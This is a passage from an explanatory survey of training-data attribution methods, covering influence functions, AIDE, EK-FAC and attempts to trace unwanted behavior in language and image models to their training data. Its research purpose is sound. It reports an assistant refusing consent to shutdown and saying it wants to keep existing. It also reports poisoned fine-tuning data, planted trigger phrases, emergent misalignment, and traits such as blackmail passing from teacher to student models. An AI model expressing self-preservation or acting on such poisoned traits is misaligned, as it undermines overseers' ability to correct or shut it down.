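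### How well the methods fit these wishes

Most attribution methods estimate how removing one example would change the loss. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, no developers chose this measure, and only 11 of the choices were for how removing a group of examples would change the loss. They also counted 26 cases in which developers wanted to know what kind of data was lacking. Attribution methods can't score data that nobody has collected, so they used extra weight on existing examples as a substitute.

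The mismatch comes partly from how the results are presented. An influence function can estimate the effects of removing an example and of giving it extra weight from the same number. Removal changes the example's weight by −1/*n*, and giving it ten times the weight changes it by +9/*n*, so the predicted effect of the extra weight is −9 times that of removal. A display could show both without computing new gradients. Koh and Liang's formula, described earlier, also covers label changes.

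But estimates for such a large change in weight can be far off. In the model with five points, the formula predicts that removing one correct point will lower θ by 0.08, so giving it ten times the weight should raise θ by 0.72. Refitting the model with that weight raises θ by only 0.26, from 0.60 to 0.86. A display can still use the formula to rank examples, but it shouldn't present the estimate as the improvement a developer will get.

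Other wishes are harder to meet. Participants wanted to examine several similar errors together, since one misclassified bird may be part of a larger problem. D3M does something similar when it averages scores over a group of failures. Participants also wanted to know whether fixing one error would harm the model elsewhere, which they can't learn from a list of examples for a single prediction. Nguyen and colleagues add that groups of training examples should make sense to the person looking at them, for instance by sharing a label.

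### Examples for and against a prediction

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing which influential examples to display, groups training examples by whether they are proponents or opponents of the predicted label and whether they have that label themselves. The last column of the table shows what each group is meant to explain when the model predicts that a photograph shows a dog rather than a fish.

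| Group | Effect on the prediction | Recorded label | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Proponent | Dog | Why it is a dog |
| Support by contrast | Proponent | Fish | Why it is not a fish |
| Oppose | Opponent | Fish | Why it might be a fish |
| Oppose by contrast | Opponent | Dog | Why it might not be a dog |

A training photograph of a fish can support the prediction "dog" because the model learns from it that fish look different from the animal in the test image. AIDE shows the two supporting groups of training examples when the prediction is correct, the "support" and "oppose" groups when it is ambiguous, and all four groups when it is wrong.

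Within each group, AIDE keeps only examples with unusually strong influence, then builds a small set E with a high value of

Σ (0.2 × size of influence + 0.8 × similarity to the test case) + 0.5 × diversity of E

where the sum runs over the examples in E. The similarity term excludes outliers that have nothing to do with the test case, and the diversity term avoids filling the display with near-duplicates. For one spam message, ordinary influence functions returned four almost identical texts about a "secret admirer".

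Nematov and colleagues used AIDE to examine a photograph of a fish that the model had classified as a dog. People appeared in the training photographs of dogs that supported this prediction and in the photographs of fish that opposed it, but not in the photographs of fish that supported it by contrast. This suggests that the model treated people as a sign of a dog, and comparing the groups gives better evidence of this than only listing photographs of dogs with people in them. The researchers then found other misclassified photographs of fish with people in them. But they looked only at errors, so they didn't establish how often the model classified such photographs correctly. They also didn't test whether removing the person from the picture changed the prediction.

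They also tested whether the display could reveal a labeling rule. They used three kinds of text messages, which were French messages, short messages with a question mark, and messages with four digits in a row. For each kind, they relabeled or added messages so that about 80% had the same label. For test messages of the same kind, the table shows the share of displayed proponents that followed the rule and the share of displayed opponents that broke it, averaged over the three rules.

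| Method | Proponents that followed the rule | Opponents that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 92% | 86% |
| Influence function | 77% | 84% |
| Datamodels | 83% | 67% |
| RelatIF | 37% | 17% |
| TracIn | 29% | 33% |

AIDE's advantage over influence functions came mostly from the short questions. Much of that advantage may come from its emphasis on similar messages, but the test did not include a method that used similarity alone. RelatIF did badly because it suppresses examples with high loss, and exceptions to a rule tend to have high loss.

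### When people like a display

Nematov and colleagues showed AIDE's explanations of dog and fish photographs to 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors. Among the more experienced participants, 88% agreed that the explanation helped them understand the model's wrong prediction, compared with 67% of the less experienced ones. Slightly fewer of the more experienced participants, but more of the less experienced ones, said the explanation helped them see how to improve the model. All the participants agreed that the contrast between groups of training examples was useful.

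These answers don't show that anyone found a fault. Participants did not have to name the feature that misled the model or decide which training examples to change. Captions also told them how to read each group, for example that the model predicted "dog" because the image looked like the dogs shown. The researchers did not include another method for comparison because they feared participants would guess which one they were supposed to prefer. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether a few ordinary photographs of dogs and fish would have received similar ratings.

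Displays of similar training examples raise a further problem, because similarity is not the same as influence. *AI-tribution* (2026) showed 26 people the training songs most similar to pieces of generated music. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) treats similarity and influence as separate approaches to attribution in music. In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, García and Pardo (2024) connect them by assuming that a copy or near-copy of a training work is a sign that the work influenced the model. That assumption is reasonable for a copied melody, but less so for a shared style. A generated song may resemble one training song only because both resemble hundreds of others, and removing that one song from the training data might change nothing. People could find such a display interesting and easy to use even if it gave them the wrong idea of what the model had learned from.

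### How accurately do real reviewers correct labels?

Neither the tests of CINCER, HILDIF and AIDE nor the two practitioner studies measured how accurately real people recognize mislabeled examples that an influence ranking flags. Zhu and Cangelosi inspected the 20 highest-ranked MNIST images themselves but had no independent set of correct labels to check their judgments against.

In an experiment, researchers could give reviewers a mixture of highly ranked examples, some with wrong labels and others that are unusual but correctly labeled. Half the reviewers would see each example alone, and the other half would also see the training example that conflicts with it most. The researchers would need to count both the errors that reviewers corrected and the correct labels that they changed, because seeing a conflicting example might help people notice more wrong labels but also persuade them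 to change more correct ones.

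## Tracing unwanted behavior in large generative models to training data

A generative model produces text or images instead of choosing a class, so its training data often have no label for a reviewer to correct. Its faults are also vaguer, such as flattering users or helping with a request it should refuse, and thousands of documents could have contributed to them. Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

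The influence formula barely changes for large generative models, but it requires more computation. The test case is now a response, and its loss is the sum of −ln *p* over the response's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it.

### A factored curvature matrix

Until 2023, researchers had applied influence functions to networks with at most 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) computed them for language models with up to 52 billion. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer's curvature separately and splits it into two small matrices.

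For one token, let *a* be the list of numbers entering a layer and *s* the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers leaving it. The gradient for the layer's weights is *s* *a*ᵀ, and the layer's curvature is an average of products of *a* and *s*. The approximation averages the two parts separately:

A = average of a aᵀ and S = average of s sᵀ

Leaving damping aside, the product of the inverse curvature and a gradient matrix G is then

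H⁻¹G ≈ S⁻¹ G A⁻¹

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries. A and S together have two million. Inverting the full matrix takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations, while inverting A and S takes about 2 × 10⁹.

Averaging separately is exact only if the sizes of *a* and *s* are unrelated. For example, if *a*² and *s*² are both 1 for one token and both 3 for another, the average of their products is 5, but the product of their averages is 4. EK-FAC corrects for this by keeping the directions that A and S define and measuring the average curvature along each of them, which here would replace the 4 with 5.

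Grosse and colleagues checked the influence scores against the proximal Bregman response function rather than retraining. EK-FAC was about as accurate as stochastic estimation and much faster. The researchers applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which leaves out the attention layers that move information between tokens.

### Choosing which documents to score

Even with a fast inverse, influence functions require the gradients of the training documents, and computing these for the whole pretraining corpus was infeasible. Grosse and colleagues therefore first filtered the documents with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that favors texts sharing words with the query, especially rare words. This saves a lot of computation but may exclude documents that express the same idea in different words.

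They therefore also searched unfiltered text, computing each document's gradient once and using it for dozens of queries. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the corpus and expected to have missed documents more influential than the ones they found.

### From shared words to shared themes

In one query, a person asks an AI assistant whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and writes that it would like to go on existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, all 20 of the most influential passages shared short strings of words with this response, but most were unrelated to its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another argued that an Israeli governing coalition had no right to "continue existing".

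The top passages for the 52-billion-parameter model shared few words with the response. The first was a science fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, seems lonely and asks the crew why they have to leave. In the second, a man dying of thirst in a desert faces a snake. The third, from the filtered search, was a dialogue between the body parts of someone with chronic illness. Grosse and colleagues see a common theme of wanting to go on living or operating.

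The influence scores do not establish that the assistant learned to plead for its life from science fiction. Influence was spread over many passages, so deleting the Hal scene would probably have changed very little. The scores also came from pretrained models, while the assistant had been fine-tuned, so the search could not find any fine-tuning example that may have taught it to talk this way. Basu and colleagues' ImageNet results also showed that a sensible-looking list of influential examples is weak evidence.

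Surprisingly, a training passage's influence fell to nearly zero when Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of its key phrases. A passage can therefore state the same fact that the model repeats and still get an influence score near zero. That score may correctly reflect what the model learned from the passage, even though a reader judging by topic alone would call it a mistake.

### Tests with a known answer

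A list of plausible passages is hard to evaluate. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set up tasks in which they knew which training examples should rank highest. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

In the first task, they mixed 20 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers with different numbers of harmless examples. After fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, Llama 2 was almost as safe as before, giving harmful answers to 0.48% of new harmful requests. With 20 harmful examples among 250, it gave harmful answers to 90.48%. The harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group, so a good method should rank them highest when tracing a harmful answer to training data. The other tasks were to find training examples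 with the same class or the same planted trigger phrase as the test case.

The table shows how often the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was of the expected kind. DataInf is a fast approximation of influence functions for LoRA. Feature similarity compares the model's internal representations of the two texts without using gradients.

| Task | Chance | Gradient dot product | Stochastic estimation | DataInf | Feature similarity |
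|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 of 80 | 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, five classes | about 20% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammar changes, ten classes | about 10% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | about 10% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

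The influence methods did no better than chance when harmful examples were rare, which is the situation a developer is most likely to face. For an answer about insider trading, two of them ranked an explanation of linear regression first. The three methods did a little better at finding trigger phrases. They were right 72% to 73% of the time with one trigger in the data and 26% to 43% of the time with five. Feature similarity was right 100% of the time in both cases.

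Feature similarity also has limits. In the hardest version of the first task, the example it ranked first was harmful 96% of the time for the second model, Mistral, but its top 20 contained only 16.1% of the harmful examples. Deleting those 20 would have removed about three of the 20 harmful examples.

### Why the scores failed

Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence functions work poorly on large language models. The inverse-Hessian calculation has large errors in models of this size. It is also unclear when fine-tuning has converged, so there is no obvious set of parameters at which to apply the formula. The most fundamental reason, in their view, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not change the model's behavior.

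Their results support the first reason. Stochastic estimation gave almost the same results as the dot product in most of the tests, so the inverse Hessian, as they computed it, hardly affected the ranking. Hanawa and colleagues had already found that the plain dot product keeps returning the same few examples with large gradients. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against these approximations, but weaker evidence against influence functions with a better curvature matrix, such as EK-FAC.

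The third reason needs some care because an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the response's loss, so a change that doesn't affect that loss already scores zero. But the loss measures the probability of only one wording. A training example can make that wording of a harmful answer slightly less probable while the model continues to give equally harmful answers in other words.

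### Scoring examples against a behavior

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that ordinary influence scores favor training examples that superficially resemble the query, and they try to remove this dependence on wording. They cite a study in which a simple word-matching search rivaled or beat influence methods at finding the sources of facts.

Their alternative uses a direction inside the model. At each layer, the model represents a text as a long list of numbers called activations. For some behaviors, researchers can find a direction *v* in the space of these lists along which the activations move when the behavior is present. Kowal and colleagues used such directions for "evil" and for sycophancy. The strength of the behavior for an input *x* is the dot product *v* · *a*(*x*), and its gradient takes the place of the gradient of the response's loss:

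concept influence of *z* = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Up to sign, this estimates how much more strongly the direction would be active if *z* had more weight in training.

Replacing H with the identity matrix, and making a similar simplification for the layers below, reduces the score to the dot product of *v* and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Two scores that take less compute follow from this. Projection difference measures the difference along *v* between the activations for the training answer and those for the answer the model would give by itself. Vector filter measures only the training answer's activations along *v*.

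Comparing a training answer with the model's own answer to the same question can change the ranking. Suppose one training answer measures 3.0 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer measures 2.8, while a second training answer measures 1.0 and the model's own measures −1.0. Vector filter ranks the first training answer higher, 3.0 to 1.0, but projection difference ranks the second higher, 2.0 to 0.2, because it would teach the model something new.

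To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on data known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on examples with a narrow fault, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Half of the examples in each of four datasets were faulty. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, trained again, and had another language model rate how evil or sycophantic the retrained models were. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the ratings in every setting, and Concept Influence did best on all four datasets in the main tests. On 1,000 training examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about as long as an ordinary influence function. Projection difference took 142 seconds and vector filter took 57, and both performed nearly as well as ordinary influence functions in many settings.

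Retraining makes this stronger evidence than a list of plausible documents. But half the examples in each dataset were faulty, and at that share even the gradient dot product was right 95% of the time in Li and colleagues' first task. A developer also has to name the behavior beforehand and find a direction for it.

A similar approach has worked on unwanted behavior that nobody introduced deliberately. During one stage of its training, OLMo 2 7B, a language model with public training data, began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to find the training examples responsible. Filtering out those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behavior.

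### Deleting, repeating and rewriting the same examples

Filtering out the training examples linked to a behavior often does little to remove it. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied broad habits that OLMo models pick up in fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, or telling people that their feelings are valid. They tried many attribution methods to choose which examples to remove, but retraining without those examples had little effect on most of the habits.

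Either the methods picked the wrong examples or deletion is a poor way to change what the model learns. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* separates these explanations by treating the same examples in different ways. It studies abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. The researchers used 300 such questions to score the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then selected the 2.5% of examples that most encouraged abstention and the 2.5% that most discouraged it. One example that encouraged abstention paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional.

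They then retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their answers while keeping the questions, with the training data in the same order each time. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted, and other weights produced no consistent pattern either. Replacing the answers made the models abstain more often when the new answers declined to reply, and less often when the new answers attempted a reply.

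A calculation with invented numbers shows why rewriting an example can have a much larger effect than deleting it. If an example's original answer pushes the model toward abstaining by 0.1 units and an explicit refusal to answer would push it by 2, deleting the example changes the total by −0.1, while rewriting it changes the total by +1.9. Almost any example would push the model further toward abstaining if rewritten as a refusal, so random examples are the right baseline. Rewriting those had a substantially smaller effect. The influence scores had therefore identified questions whose answers strongly affect this behavior, even though deleting them had almost no effect.

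This makes an influence ranking useful to a developer as a list of examples to edit. It is much weaker as an explanation, because rewriting an example can change a behavior that the original example may not have caused. The advantage of rewriting also varied during training. When the researchers rewrote the examples that already encouraged abstention, the effect was often large at first and then faded.

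### When reading the documents is enough

A developer who can describe an unwanted behavior may not need influence scores, because they can use another language model to check each training document for it. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) report that this can work well when the behavior is obvious from the documents. It becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

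Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, produces such signals. Rosser and colleagues describe work by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from a teacher model to its student, even after filtering removed the documents that obviously displayed the trait. Their method, GradDiff, can identify a trait planted in a teacher's data without a prior description of the trait. That would give a developer something specific to test, which is often more useful than a ranking of documents that all look harmless.

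*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) lists possible reasons why traits survive filtering. Some remaining examples may show a trait too mildly for a filter to catch, yet together be enough to teach it. The trait may also spread through subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model with the same starting parameters through data unrelated to that trait. In that case, even a perfect attribution method would return documents that look fine to a reader.

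An example's effect can also depend on what else is in the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that a model trained on one set of bad examples alone gave misaligned responses 7% of the time, about the same as before training. When clean, contrasting examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16% for prompts with a feature that marked the bad examples. The contrast apparently taught the model to connect the bad behavior with that feature. Removing the clean examples would reduce the behavior, so a method that scores examples by the effect of removing them could identify harmless documents as causes.

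### Adding up scores over topics

If many documents each contribute slightly to a behavior, adding up their scores may reveal an influence that is too small to detect in any single score. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) consider the scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret. They sorted web documents from the pretraining data of OLMo 3 7B into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 combinations such as "Social Life" and "Q&A Forum". They scored about 10,000 documents from each combination for their influence on four multiple-choice tests, and averaged the results. If the errors in individual scores are independent, averaging 10,000 of them reduces the error by a factor of 100.

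Average scores for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for the other three tests, which covered science reasoning, science knowledge and social science knowledge. Those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. The combination that most supported SocialIQA was literature in a customer support format, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA and had negative scores for the other three tests. These texts were short and contained a lot of dialogue, which makes the result less strange than the label suggests.

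Matlin and colleagues tested whether the pattern was causal by training the model to forget high-scoring text, then comparing the damage with that from forgetting random text on the same topics. Forgetting the high-scoring text did clearly more damage on only one of the four benchmarks, SocialIQA, where accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points more in the typical comparison (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.2). On two others, the extra damage was about 0.2 points and not clearly different from zero. On science reasoning, forgetting random text did slightly more damage.

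Averaging scores over a group can also hide a few harmful documents. If ten harmful documents in a group of 10,000 each have a score of 50 and the rest average zero, the group's average is only 0.05. Grouping by topic and format would help with a behavior that comes mostly from, say, advice forums, but a trait that a student model inherits from its teacher may not belong to any topic. The study took about 37,000 hours of computing on H200 chips and covered 5.7 million documents, less than half a percent of the corpus.

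### Images that depend on no single example

Searching for the training examples responsible for an output assumes that such examples exist. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this for diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. For each generated image, they removed one unit of training data at a time, such as a photograph or everything by one artist, and measured how much the image changed. They call the largest of these changes the image's counterfactual radius. If this radius is close to zero, no single unit was necessary for the image.

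Instead of retraining for every removal, they built generators from many smaller networks, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove a photograph, they switched off the networks trained on it. This left the other networks unchanged, avoiding both the approximations of influence functions and the noise of a new training run.

According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these ensembles on datasets ranging from 256 to more than 160,000 images. The radius shrank as a power law of dataset size, so each tenfold increase in data divided it by about the same factor. They call this attribution decay. In large enough datasets, removing any one photograph, or all the work of any one artist, often left the generated image essentially unchanged. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reproduces an example from a model trained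 on the work of 744 artists, with the original image next to the versions the model would have produced if each artist in turn had been left out.

Switching off a network also removes what it learned from other images, so the design could have affected the result. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets and found the same decay. It also persisted when they removed the same fraction of the data each time, which rules out the simplest explanation, that one image is just a smaller part of a larger dataset.

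This is the near-duplicate problem on a much larger scale. An image can depend heavily on a style that fifty artists share without depending on any one of them. It isn't known whether the decay also occurs in large language models, but Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that it may.

### Showing a user the examples behind an output

A list of the five most influential training examples looks the same whether those five determined the output or barely affected it. If 100,000 documents contributed about equally, noise in the scores decides which five appear. The list should therefore include an estimate of how much the output would change without those examples. If the estimated change is very small, it would be more honest to tell the user that no small set of examples accounts for the output.

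Users also need to know which data the system searched. Someone who asks why an assistant refused a request may see a passage from a novel, even though the refusal came from fine-tuning data that the search didn't cover. If the display uses feature similarity, it should label the results "similar examples" rather than "sources", especially when money or blame depends on them. The law professor James Grimmelmann told MIT that working attribution could show whether a resemblance to a protected work came from copying or coincidence, but that the new results give reason to think attribution will fail for the models people care about.

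Developers can test an uncertain list of influential training examples. They might have a language model read the documents first, then use scores to look for groups of examples rather than single ones. They can then rewrite or remove a group to see whether the behavior changes. Ordinary users can't run this test because they see only the list.
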